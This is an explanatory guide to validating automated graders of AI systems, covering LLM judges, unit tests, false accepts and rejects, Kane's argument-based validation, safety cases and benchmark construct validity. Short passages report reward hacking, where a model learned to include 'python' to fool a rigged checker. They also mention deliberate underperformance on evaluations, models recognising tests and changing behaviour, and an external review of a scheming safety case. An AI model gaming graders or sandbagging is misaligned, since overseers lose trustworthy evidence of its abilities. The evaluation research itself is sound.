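# How to Validate Automated Grading of AI Systems

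## What an automated grader does and what its verdict claims

Automated grading of AI systems uses software to decide whether an AI system's output is good enough. A developer, a government institute or an outside auditor gives the system a set of tasks, collects its responses, and runs a program that marks each response pass or fail or gives it a score. The program may be a few lines of code that compare two numbers, or another large language model (LLM) with written instructions on what to look for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, defines the practice in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), as scoring "performed without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". People still write the tasks and criteria and set the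 pass mark, but they no longer look at every answer.

Automated grading is older than language models. Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, had a computer scoring school essays in the 1960s, and by 1999 the Educational Testing Service was running a program called e-rater alongside human readers on the essays of the GMAT, the business-school entrance test. Programmers had long written unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark made these a standard grader for language models in 2021. In 2023, several research groups proposed LLM judges, strong language models that grade free text as a cheap substitute for human raters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes how developers now also train models on the grades, a method that underlies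 most open reasoning models. Standards have lagged behind these developments. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide, the US standards institute NIST acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### From one answer to a verdict

Suppose a company wants to put an AI assistant on its customer help line. It requires the assistant to answer at least 90% of customers' questions acceptably. The company draws 1,000 questions from its records, collects the assistant's answers, and has an LLM judge grade them. The judge passes 920 of the answers.

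The judge passed 92% of the assistant's answers, but the 90% standard applies to the share of answers that are acceptable, so the pass rate does not by itself show that the assistant meets the standard. The assistant is the evaluated system, and the judge is the grader. The verdict is the conclusion that the assistant meets the standard. The construct is the quality that the verdict is about, which here is the acceptability of answers to customers.

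In one of the 1,000 exchanges, a customer asks whether she can still return headphones she bought five weeks ago. The assistant replies that she can and that it has issued the refund. The judge reads the exchange and passes it, as it does 919 others. The company then divides the 920 passes by 1,000 and compares the result with its pass mark.

Things can go wrong before grading starts. If the company's policy leaves five-week returns to the discretion of staff, two experts may disagree about the right answer, so no grade is clearly correct. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asks for a script without naming a file path. The tests look for the script at one particular path, so a competent system fails. The response may also be misleading. A hosting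 provider can serve a compressed or misconfigured copy of the model, so the company tests a different version from the one its customers will use. Data left over from earlier runs can raise or lower a system's score. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the saved history of previous attempts.

The judge then grades the assistant's work. It may misread the returns policy or accept the assistant's false claim that it issued a refund. It may also grade the same submission differently each time. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as checking bills and planning trips. When the LLM judge repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions, six received both a pass and a fail.

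Averaging verdicts into a score can mislead. Many evaluations split a task into several criteria and pass a response only if it meets every one. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a response satisfies, and those mistakes are independent, it will wrongly fail about 15% of perfect responses to a task with eight criteria. The score also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. In ShellBench, the mean pass rate was 44.4% for a single attempt, 61.2% when one success in three attempts was enough, and 28.2% when all three had to succeed. Even with a perfect judge, the company's 92% would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way at the 95% confidence level, because of chance in which 1,000 questions it drew.

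The last step, from average to verdict, can go wrong even when every grade is right. One ShellBench task asks an assistant to use a folder of conflicting records to choose a restaurant that a whole dinner party can reach, afford and eat at. Of 531 attempts, 522 (98%) chose the right restaurant, but only 152 (28.6%) passed. The rubric (the written list of criteria) also required the answer to name the files behind its budget and timing, and 331 attempts failed on that alone. The request did ask for the files, and the grader applied its criterion, but 28.6% badly understates the models' ability to pick a restaurant.

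### Kinds of grader

Graders differ mainly in what they compare with what, and this fixes what they can detect.

The simplest graders compare an answer with a stored one. *EvoSkill* (2026), a paper on agents that build up their own skills, describes one such program. It pulls the numbers out of the response and the reference answer, converts units such as "million", and accepts the response if the numbers agree within a tolerance, which the experiment set to zero. For a mixed answer like "March 1977", it also checks that the key words appear somewhere in the response. The program is fast and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't check meaning, so it would presumably accept a sentence denying that the event took place in March 1977. More often, graders of this kind make the opposite error and reject correct answers. Anthropic reports that a rigid grader on CORE-Bench, a benchmark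 of reproducing scientific results, penalised "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across studies of rule-based checkers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general-science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

Unit tests grade code by running it. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, a proposed fix passes if the failing tests now succeed and no working test breaks. Even when the tests are correct, they detect wrong behaviour only on the inputs somebody thought to include, and they don't check whether the code is readable or fits the project. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found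 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. METR adds that the agents, unlike a human contributor, had no chance to revise after feedback, so the result is better evidence about how to interpret the score than about what the agents could ultimately do.

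When an AI system takes actions, a grader can compare the resulting state of the world with the state the task required. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader can check the database for the reservation. On the headphones question, this check would catch the refund that never happened, which a judge reading only the conversation might miss. But it can't distinguish a helpful message from a curt or confusing one, because both leave the database in the same state. The required state can also be defined too narrowly. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ²-bench after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that, according to Anthropic, served the customer better than the expected solution.

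A proof checker is a very strict grader. Lean, a widely used one, takes a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if each step follows. Acceptance certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem someone meant to pose. For example, a careless translation might ask for a proof that every number both greater than five and smaller than three has some property. No such number exists, so the proof is trivial and Lean accepts it, even though it shows nothing about the intended problem.

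LLM judges are used when no program can specify what a good answer looks like. Anthropic's guide sketches one that uses a rubric to check whether the agent in a refund conversation showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and grounded its reply in the company's policy. A judge can assess these qualities even when the reply is worded in a way nobody foresaw. But it has only the material in its prompt to go on, and it can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. Gupta and Joshi report that one LLM grader accepted 33.6% of incorrect mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another model-based grader in their survey, tested on deliberately corrupted answers, accepted only 2.0% of the bad ones but rejected 39.2% of the good ones. They seem right to conclude that whether a grader leans toward accepting bad answers or rejecting good ones depends on what it checks and who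 built it, and that the family it belongs to is a poor guide.

Some judges are agents themselves. The judge in ShellBench opens the files that the evaluated system created or changed and grades one criterion per turn, without access to the reference answer. Opening the files matters for work such as spreadsheets. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* that converting a spreadsheet to plain text destroys the formulas that a criterion may be about. They give their judge read-only access because an agent that can open the files could also alter the work it is grading. Many evaluations combine different kinds of grader. Anthropic's refund example pairs the rubric with a check that the ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed".

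### The two errors

A grader that returns pass or fail can be wrong in two ways. A false accept is a pass for an output that should fail, and a false reject is a fail for an output that should pass. To count them, someone has to establish the right grade independently. People usually do this, and the grade they settle on is the reference label. Suppose the company's staff label 240 answers and then compare their labels with the judge's grades (the counts are invented):

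| | Staff: acceptable | Staff: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 141 | 18 (false accepts) | 159 |
| Judge fails | 9 (false rejects) | 72 | 81 |
| Total | 150 | 90 | 240 |

Sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes, here 141 of 150, or 94%. Specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails, here 72 of 90, or 80%. Youden's J is the sum of the two minus one, which is 0.74 here. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose grades carry no information. A judge that passes everything, for example, has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so its J is 0. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that such a judge reports a score of 100% however many of the answers are actually acceptable.

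ShellBench provides a real table of this form. Human annotators graded individual criteria without seeing the judge's decisions, and 278 of those decisions received a reference label. The judge passed 186 of the 202 criteria that people passed (92%) and failed 64 of the 76 that people failed (84%). These rates describe only the sample, because Koc and colleagues picked the decisions partly by the judge's verdict, which changes the mix of passes and fails. They also had no human grades for whole tasks.

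Papers disagree about which outcome to call positive, and a reader who misses the difference can reverse a result. Lee and colleagues treat "correct" as positive. Dücker and colleagues build their main measure around criteria that the work does not meet, because 66.3% of the criteria in their data are met, and a grader that always answered "met" would be right that often without finding a single fault. From here on, positive always means acceptable, and figures from papers with the opposite convention are converted to match. The share of unmet criteria that a grader catches is therefore specificity here, though Dücker and colleagues call it recall.

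The judge accepted 920 of the company's 1,000 answers, so the number of truly acceptable answers is 920 minus the false accepts plus the false rejects. If the judge made 40 false accepts and no false rejects, 880 answers were acceptable and the sample falls short of the 90% standard. With 10 false accepts and 30 false rejects, 940 were acceptable. The sample meets the standard only if false accepts outnumber false rejects by no more than 20, and neither number can be determined from the 920 figure.

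### What each error costs

When a grade certifies a system, a false accept hides a fault that will reach users, while a false reject may delay or block a system that deserved to pass. How much each matters depends on the use. A wrong answer about opening hours wastes a customer's trip, but a wrong answer about a medicine could do far more harm. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a similar point about hiring software, where one firm may mostly fear missing strong candidates and another may mostly want to filter out weak ones. The two error rates also apply to groups of different sizes, so the lower rate can produce more errors. Suppose an assistant exactly meets a 90% standard, with 900 acceptable answers in 1,000, and the judge has the error rates in the table above. The judge wrongly fails 6% of the 900 acceptable answers (54) and wrongly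 passes 20% of the 100 unacceptable ones (20). The assistant therefore scores 86.6% and is graded as missing a standard that it meets.

An imperfect grader can still rank two systems correctly, even when their scores are wrong, if it has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. The expected pass rate equals (1 − specificity) + J × (the true share of acceptable outputs), so the expected gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by J. With J at 0.74, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 7.4, but the order stays the same. The order can change if the errors affect one system more than the other. Anthropic describes tasks in METR's time-horizon benchmark that told models to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. This penalized models that followed the instruction relative to models that ignored it.

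When a grader is used in training, the system it evaluates adapts to it. A false reject withholds reward from good work, which deprives the model of learning signal, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). A false accept rewards bad work. It is unclear which error does more harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak test score of 0.896 with 50% false rejects and 5% false accepts, and 0.878 with the rates swapped, but warns that such differences do not establish a general preference. In another code-generation experiment, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, false accepts did more damage at equal J. The model scored 14.6 when false accepts dominated, 16.0 when false rejects dominated, and 20.8 with clean grades.

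Whether the model can learn to trigger the error seems to matter more than either rate. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Training can also work despite test suites that are merely too lenient. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), close to half of the reward wrongly given under such suites went to programs with real bugs, yet training did not make wrong programs more common overall. But when researchers rigged a checker for arithmetic problems to reward wrong answers that contained the word "python", the model learned to include the word, a case of reward hacking (getting a high grade without doing the task). Its true success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

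## Writing down the argument from score to verdict

Whether a judge with 94% sensitivity and 80% specificity is good enough depends on what someone wants to conclude from its grades. A company that only wants to know if this month's assistant beats last month's can tolerate grading errors that would undermine a claim that the assistant meets a 90% standard. Validation therefore has to start with the claim. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences" (quoted in *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). The American testing profession's joint standards, which Shepard (2016) discusses in *Evaluating test validity*, now define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses.

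The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), he complained that test developers had plenty of guidance on how to run each kind of study but very little on which studies to run. This encouraged them to collect the easiest evidence to get. He proposed writing two arguments. The interpretive argument sets out the inferences and assumptions that lead from a score to a conclusion or decision. The validity argument gives the reasons for believing the interpretive argument.

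Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra calculus requires, and that the cut-off score separates students who are ready from those who aren't. It also assumes, usually without noticing, that the remedial course works. Kane would spend little effort on proving that calculus requires algebra, because hardly anyone doubts it. The cut-off deserves more scrutiny, because the argument is only as strong as its weakest assumptions.

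### Four inferences

In Kane's later work, the chain has four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) summarises this work for medical educators. Each inference rests on assumptions and has possible defeaters, which are reasons the conclusion might be false despite the evidence for it.

Scoring is the inference from an output to its grade, and it assumes that the grade captures what matters about the output. The inference fails if a judge misreads the returns policy, or if a test suite never runs the faulty part of a program.

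Generalization is the inference from the grades on these tasks to the result that similar tasks and runs would have given. Kane observes that anyone who reports "John got a 60 on the placement test" is assuming that the day, the room and the scorer made no difference. For an AI system, the equivalents are the draw of tasks and the randomness in the system's responses and in the judge. If a second draw of tasks or a second run gave a clearly different score, the inference would fail.

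Extrapolation is the step from performance in the test to performance in use. It assumes that the first predicts the second. A larger sample doesn't help with this, because even a million archived questions would not show how customers write when they know that software will answer them.

The decision inference goes from expected performance to an action, and rests on assumptions about what the possible outcomes are worth. Cook and Hatala illustrate it with the prostate-specific antigen test. The test is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. Antigen levels are often raised in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers the test finds often doesn't improve the outcome.

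The later inferences depend on the earlier ones, but not the reverse. If the algebra test actually measures reading skill, the college can't justify using it to place students. But the test may measure algebra well and still place students badly, for example because the calculus teacher covers the algebra anyway. The same scores can therefore justify one use and not another. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* applies the four inferences to a checklist for preparing a surgical robot, and concludes that the evidence supports using the scores to give trainees feedback but not to accredit them.

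### The argument for the help-line assistant

The company's 90% standard is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which version of the assistant it covers, which questions, or who decides what is acceptable. A usable claim might read: "Over the next six months, this version of the assistant, with its present instructions and tools, will answer at least 90% of help-line questions in a way that trained staff applying the written policy would accept. The company may therefore let it answer customers without staff checking each reply."

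| Inference | What the company concludes | What it assumes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Since the judge passed 920 of the 1,000 answers, at least 900 are acceptable | False accepts outnumber false rejects by no more than 20 | The judge passes answers that report refunds the assistant never issued |
| Generalization | At least 90% of answers to all the questions in the records would be acceptable | The 1,000 questions are a random draw, and one response to each is typical | Most of the questions come from one busy week, or a second run scores much lower |
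| Extrapolation | The same will hold for the next six months of live questions | Future questions resemble past ones, and customers get the version that the company tested | Customers phrase questions differently for software, the policy changes, or the provider updates the model |
| Decision | The company should launch the assistant | One unacceptable answer in ten is tolerable, whatever the question | The bad answers cluster on refunds, or customers who get one can't reach a person |

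Writing the steps side by side shows that sampling error and grading errors must fit within the same small margin. The score is two points above the standard, and sampling error takes up about 1.7 of them. For the lower end of its 95% range to be above 90%, the company needs at least 918 acceptable answers in the sample, so false accepts may outnumber false rejects by only two, rather than the 20 allowed when considering the sample alone.

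Scoring looks like the weakest step, because the judge passed 18 of the 90 answers that staff had marked unacceptable. Extrapolation looks next weakest, because the company has no evidence about live customers. The company can take other assumptions for granted, such as that its software adds up the passes correctly. Kane notes that checking every assumption would never end, because each check brings in assumptions of its own. A psychologist who measures reaction times trusts the physics behind the timer unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

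If an assumption fails, the company can sometimes still make a narrower claim. For example, it could send every question about returns to staff and let the assistant handle the rest. It would then have to recalculate the pass rate and the judge's error rates without the returns questions, because both may differ on the remaining questions.

### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

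Some claims are much further from the evidence than others. Salaudeen and colleagues separate claims about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which is abstract. Accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. They ask which kind of claim is being made and whether it is about what the evaluator measured. If it isn't, they ask whether the measurement supports the claim directly or only through another construct.

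Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a developer claims only that its model answers such questions accurately, GPQA measures exactly that, so the developer mainly has to show that the questions cover the subject and that the result holds in other settings. If the claim is about answering scientific questions in general, the developer would need to show that GPQA scores predict this different criterion, for instance by comparing them with results on real graduate examinations. Salaudeen and colleagues find no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. A claim about general reasoning needs the most evidence. The scores should correlate with other measures of reasoning and should not simply reflect remembered facts, and neither has been settled for GPQA.

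The scheme is useful because it lets a benchmark support a narrow claim even when it fails to support a broad one. It also shows why a claim that rests on an automated grader needs extra evidence. "Staff would accept at least 90% of these answers" is about a criterion, and Salaudeen and colleagues hold that someone who measures the criterion itself needs no further proof that the measurement predicts it. But the company measured how often the judge passed an answer, which is a different criterion, so it has to show that the judge's grades predict those of staff. The same is true for anyone who uses a fallible grader. If the company advertised the assistant as "trustworthy", it would be making a claim about a construct, and neither the judge's grades nor the staff's would be enough to support it. The next section covers how well benchmarks support such claims, including the findings of a review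 of 445 benchmarks.

### Three accounts of validity

Kane's is one of three influential accounts of what makes a measurement valid. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of lawful relations to other constructs and to observable things. They considered a test valid if its scores behave as the network predicts. Samuel Messick, and Kane after him, asked instead whether the evidence justifies how people interpret and use a score. In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a causal account, in which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

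The philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues for the first account in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026). To measure reasoning, he would start with a network from human psychology in which reasoning includes tasks such as continuing a number sequence, rises with working memory, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers would then build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, combine these into a reasoning score, and run many models on all the benchmarks. If the correlations differed from the predictions, they would revise the benchmarks or the network.

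Freiesleben objects to the causal account on the grounds that nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study the internals of models have traced mechanisms for narrow abilities such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. He also objects that Messick and Kane examine what people infer from a score but give little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepts that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. Freiesleben adds that these networks should be easier to test on models than on people, because researchers can run the same model on as many benchmarks as they like.

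Freiesleben is right about reasoning, but his argument has less force for a pass-or-fail verdict. The company can define an acceptable answer by pointing to its policy and its staff, so it doesn't need a network. A verdict that names a construct does need one, but Salaudeen and colleagues, who also want such networks, observe that AI research still lacks an explicit one. Freiesleben admits that the network for humans may not transfer. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, and the correlations alone don't show whether the benchmarks or the theory is at fault. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, which is reasonable given how poor many of them are, but this also protects a borrowed theory from evidence that it doesn't fit.

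Correlations also miss a kind of error that matters for a pass mark. If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model, its errors shrink all the gaps between models by the same proportion and shift every score by the same amount. Neither change affects a correlation, so apart from sampling noise the network would look just as good as with a perfect grader. Yet the same errors can push a model that meets the standard below the pass mark. Freiesleben asks researchers to justify how each benchmark defines an error, which might expose the fault, but that step serves the same purpose as Kane's scoring inference.

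Borsboom's account is more useful here than Freiesleben's criticism suggests. It is fairly easy to investigate what caused a particular grade, even if it may be impossible to establish that reasoning exists inside a model. If the company makes a correct answer false without changing its length or tone, and the judge still passes it, something other than correctness produced the pass. There is also some merit in Borsboom's complaint that the inferential account, by including the consequences of using a test, makes validity so broad that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. Kane's separate inferences partly answer this complaint, because they let the company accept the measurement and still reject the decision.

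Kane's chain seems the best frame for a release verdict, with a network added when the verdict names a construct, and with Borsboom's causal question asked about the grader. Freiesleben allows for this combination. He mentions proposals to treat the three accounts as complementary, and he expects his own to need help from the inferential tradition when scores have legal or ethical implications, as they do in a release decision.

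### The same argument as a safety case

Engineers in nuclear energy, aviation and railways have long written arguments of this kind, which they call safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The argument has to show that the system is safe enough, not only that the developer followed a standard or used the best available tests.

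*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary abilities. The notation has claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. Some arguments divide a claim into parts, and others substitute a claim that is easier to test. Each argument has a side-claim that states what must be true for the step to work, and defeaters record how it might fail.

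In the template's main branch, the developer first lists ways the system could cause harm. For example, it could help a technical person who isn't a security expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then substitutes something measurable, a set of hacking exercises in which the system has to find a string of characters, the "flag", hidden in a target. A program can check whether the system found the flag. If the scores stay below the threshold for an apprentice, the developer concludes that the system doesn't provide that help.

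All of Kane's inferences fit this structure. Evidence that the evaluation ran without material errors supports scoring. Side-claims that the exercises represent real attacks cover generalization and extrapolation, and the threshold belongs to the decision inference. But a low score is now the reassuring result, which changes the consequences of each error. A false reject, such as a captured flag that the program fails to recognise, makes a dangerous system look safe. The developer must also show that it tried hard enough to bring out the system's abilities, using good prompts, tools and further training, and that the system didn't underperform on purpose.

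Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template assumes several side-claims without evidence, including the claim that its list of reasons for underperformance is complete. They also acknowledge that it treats each claim as either true or false, although a developer will be surer of some than of others. They suggest attaching probabilities to the claims as future work.

### Arguments written to reach a conclusion

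One defeater the template lists is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the system performs badly on. The same worry applies to the whole method, because the people who write the argument usually want the launch to go ahead, and a clear structure can make a weak case look rigorous. The usual response is to list the defeaters openly and ask outsiders to challenge the argument.

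*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a trial of this reply. Google DeepMind had published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six outside reviewers worked on it for about a day a week over three months. Two of them went through the argument element by element. Each took one branch and then criticised the other's work, and they recorded every doubt as a defeater.

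The case rested on the premise that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm. Google DeepMind labelled its support for a key part of that premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph drawing an analogy with human employees. They also offered counterexamples that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 an erroneous software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both events were accidents, and the Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike crash shows that one change that passes ordinary checks can do severe harm.

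The reviewers also found that the published case didn't define severe harm or make clear whether it covered only the language model or also its tools and safeguards. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model, so it is unknown whether such a review changes decisions.

Developers can also game a list of defeaters by filling it with doubts that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and asks authors to record why they included each defeater, how much damage it could do, and why they dismissed it, if they did. Readers should probably be suspicious of a list with no open entries. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) keeps some defeaters open to show where the case needs more evidence or argument. One open defeater is that a model might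 recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour. The paper rates this as serious for the argument that the model lacks dangerous abilities, but irrelevant to the argument that safeguards would contain it.

The company could record its refund problem in the same way, as a defeater of the scoring inference that stays open until someone compares the passed answers with the payment records. If the company dismisses the defeater instead, it should write down why, and someone with no stake in the launch should check the reason.

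## Checking that the tasks measure what the verdict names

Even if the company's judge never makes a mistake, and 92% of the 1,000 answers really are acceptable, the assistant can still miss the standard. Suppose the company drew its questions from e-mail records, but a fifth of its customers phone instead, usually because their problem is complicated. The company plans to send these callers to the assistant too. If the assistant answers 80% of their questions acceptably, its overall rate is 89.6%.

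No check of the judge would reveal this. Staff could label all 1,000 answers and agree with the judge on every one, because the answers that would have failed aren't among them. Better labels, a better judge and a statistical correction for grading errors would all improve the estimate of the share of acceptable answers to these questions under these test conditions, but they would add no information about kinds of questions the company never asked.

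### Two ways for tasks to miss the construct

Measurement specialists call the company's mistake construct under-representation, which means that the tasks leave out part of the quality that the verdict names. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. Developers often test models on questions from AIME, an American school competition that bans calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't predict performance on problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

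The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ because of something outside the construct. In one multiple-choice item from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must choose who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on BBQ and dozens of other benchmarks. The ranking by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so a model whose reasoning has improved may appear to have become less biased. The grader is not at fault, because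 comparing the chosen option with the correct one leaves almost no room for error.

### Defining the construct and choosing the tasks

The first step in guarding against both faults is to define the construct in writing, including what it leaves out and which parts need separate scores. The company might decide that an acceptable answer follows the policy, tells the truth about what the assistant has done, and makes sense to the customer. It would then list the kinds of question customers ask through every channel and sample at random within each kind. If it samples extra questions about refunds because they are rare and costly, it has to weight them back down when it computes the overall rate.

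Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark authors take such steps. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, none later than 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. Then 29 experts read those papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

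| Stage | What the reviewers found in the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Definition | 78.2% define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested |
| Tasks | Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks; 12.3% take all their items from whatever data was readily available, and another 27.0% do so in part |
| Scoring | 81.3% use exact matching for at least some items, and 17.1% use an LLM judge |
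| Statistics | 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results |
| Validity | 53.4% offer some evidence that the benchmark measures its construct; 31.2% compare it with a more realistic setting |

These figures are approximate. Only 46 of the papers had two independent reviewers, whose agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, the 53.4% is probably too high, because it counts papers that merely suggest their design captures what users want.

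After choosing the tasks, the evaluator should look for shortcuts, which are ways to get the right answer without the ability under test. The best known is contamination, where the test questions or something close to them appeared in the training data. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions unpublished and testing for prior exposure. On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests they had memorised some of the originals. Similarly, if the company's assistant can search old support tickets, it may find the reply that staff once sent to a test question. The company can block access to those tickets and see whether the score falls.

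Three of the review's eight recommendations concern scoring. One is to measure the intended ability and nothing else. 21.1% of the benchmarks ask for a structured format such as JSON, and a model may know the answer but get the format wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately, allowing retries, and validating any program or model that extracts answers from responses. GSM8K has a similar problem with arithmetic. It was meant to measure reasoning, and the model in the original paper had a calculator, but other testers may not provide one, so scores can depend on the set-up. A grader could instead accept an unevaluated expression and calculate the result itself.

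They also want authors to report sample sizes and uncertainty, and to keep the spread of ratings where people reasonably disagree instead of forcing a single right label on every item. They recommend an error analysis, in which someone reads the failures and sorts them by cause. If most failures have little to do with the construct, as on ShellBench's restaurant task, the tasks or the scoring need to change.

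### Comparing the score with other measures

A sound measure should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity). To test 56 benchmarks for both, Desai and colleagues grouped them by the concept each claims to measure and compared how they ranked 53 models.

Capability benchmarks passed the first test and mostly failed the second. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with one another, but about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks, so a high reasoning score is weak evidence of anything more specific than general ability. Safety benchmarks often failed even the first test. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, correlations between benchmarks were frequently near zero or negative. A pass on one bias benchmark is therefore weak evidence of the result on another. The low correlations don't prove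 that the benchmarks are badly designed, because, as Desai and colleagues caution, safety may have several dimensions that needn't go together.

Desai and colleagues examined what made any two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks rank models alike. When they divided the benchmarks into those with an LLM judge and those without, sharing a scoring format strongly predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.526), while sharing a concept did not (−0.058). Something other than the judge may be the cause, because benchmarks that need one presumably also ask for longer and more open answers. Even so, agreement between two judge-based scores is weaker evidence than it looks. The company would do better to confirm its 92% with a measure that involves no judge, such as how many customers come back with the same question.

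### Estimating capabilities from many benchmarks

Pairwise comparisons don't show what a group of benchmarks has in common. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tries to estimate this by combining two existing methods.

Psychologists use latent factor models, which explain many scores by a few hidden abilities:

x = Lf + e

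Here x lists one model's scores on all the benchmarks, and f lists its abilities, a smaller set. L gives how much each benchmark depends on each ability, and e is error specific to each benchmark, such as the effect of an awkward answer format. The method was developed for people, so it wasn't designed to account for model size. Larger language models score higher on almost everything, so a factor model that ignores size may produce a "general ability" factor that mostly reflects size.

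Scaling laws predict a benchmark score from model size along an S-shaped curve. A newer variant, observational scaling laws, compresses the scores on many benchmarks into a few capabilities and predicts new scores from those. But the compression method, principal component analysis, has no error term, so the quirks of individual benchmarks end up in the capability estimates.

Kearns keeps the error term and adds model size as a predictor. In his structured capabilities model, a language model with n parameters has abilities f = w log(n) + ε, where w is how strongly each ability grows with size and ε is the part of ability that size doesn't explain. These abilities produce the scores as in the factor model, after a transformation that allows for guessing and the S-shaped curve.

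Kearns tested his new factor model on 4,395 open models and 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor model attributed 72% of the variance that the subtasks share to one factor, which rose with model size. The new one found three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the "general ability" in earlier work is best explained as a stand-in for size. His own results make this doubtful, because he got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) when he kept the new model's S-shaped curve but left size out. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two standard criteria that weigh fit against complexity, but made absolute fit slightly worse.

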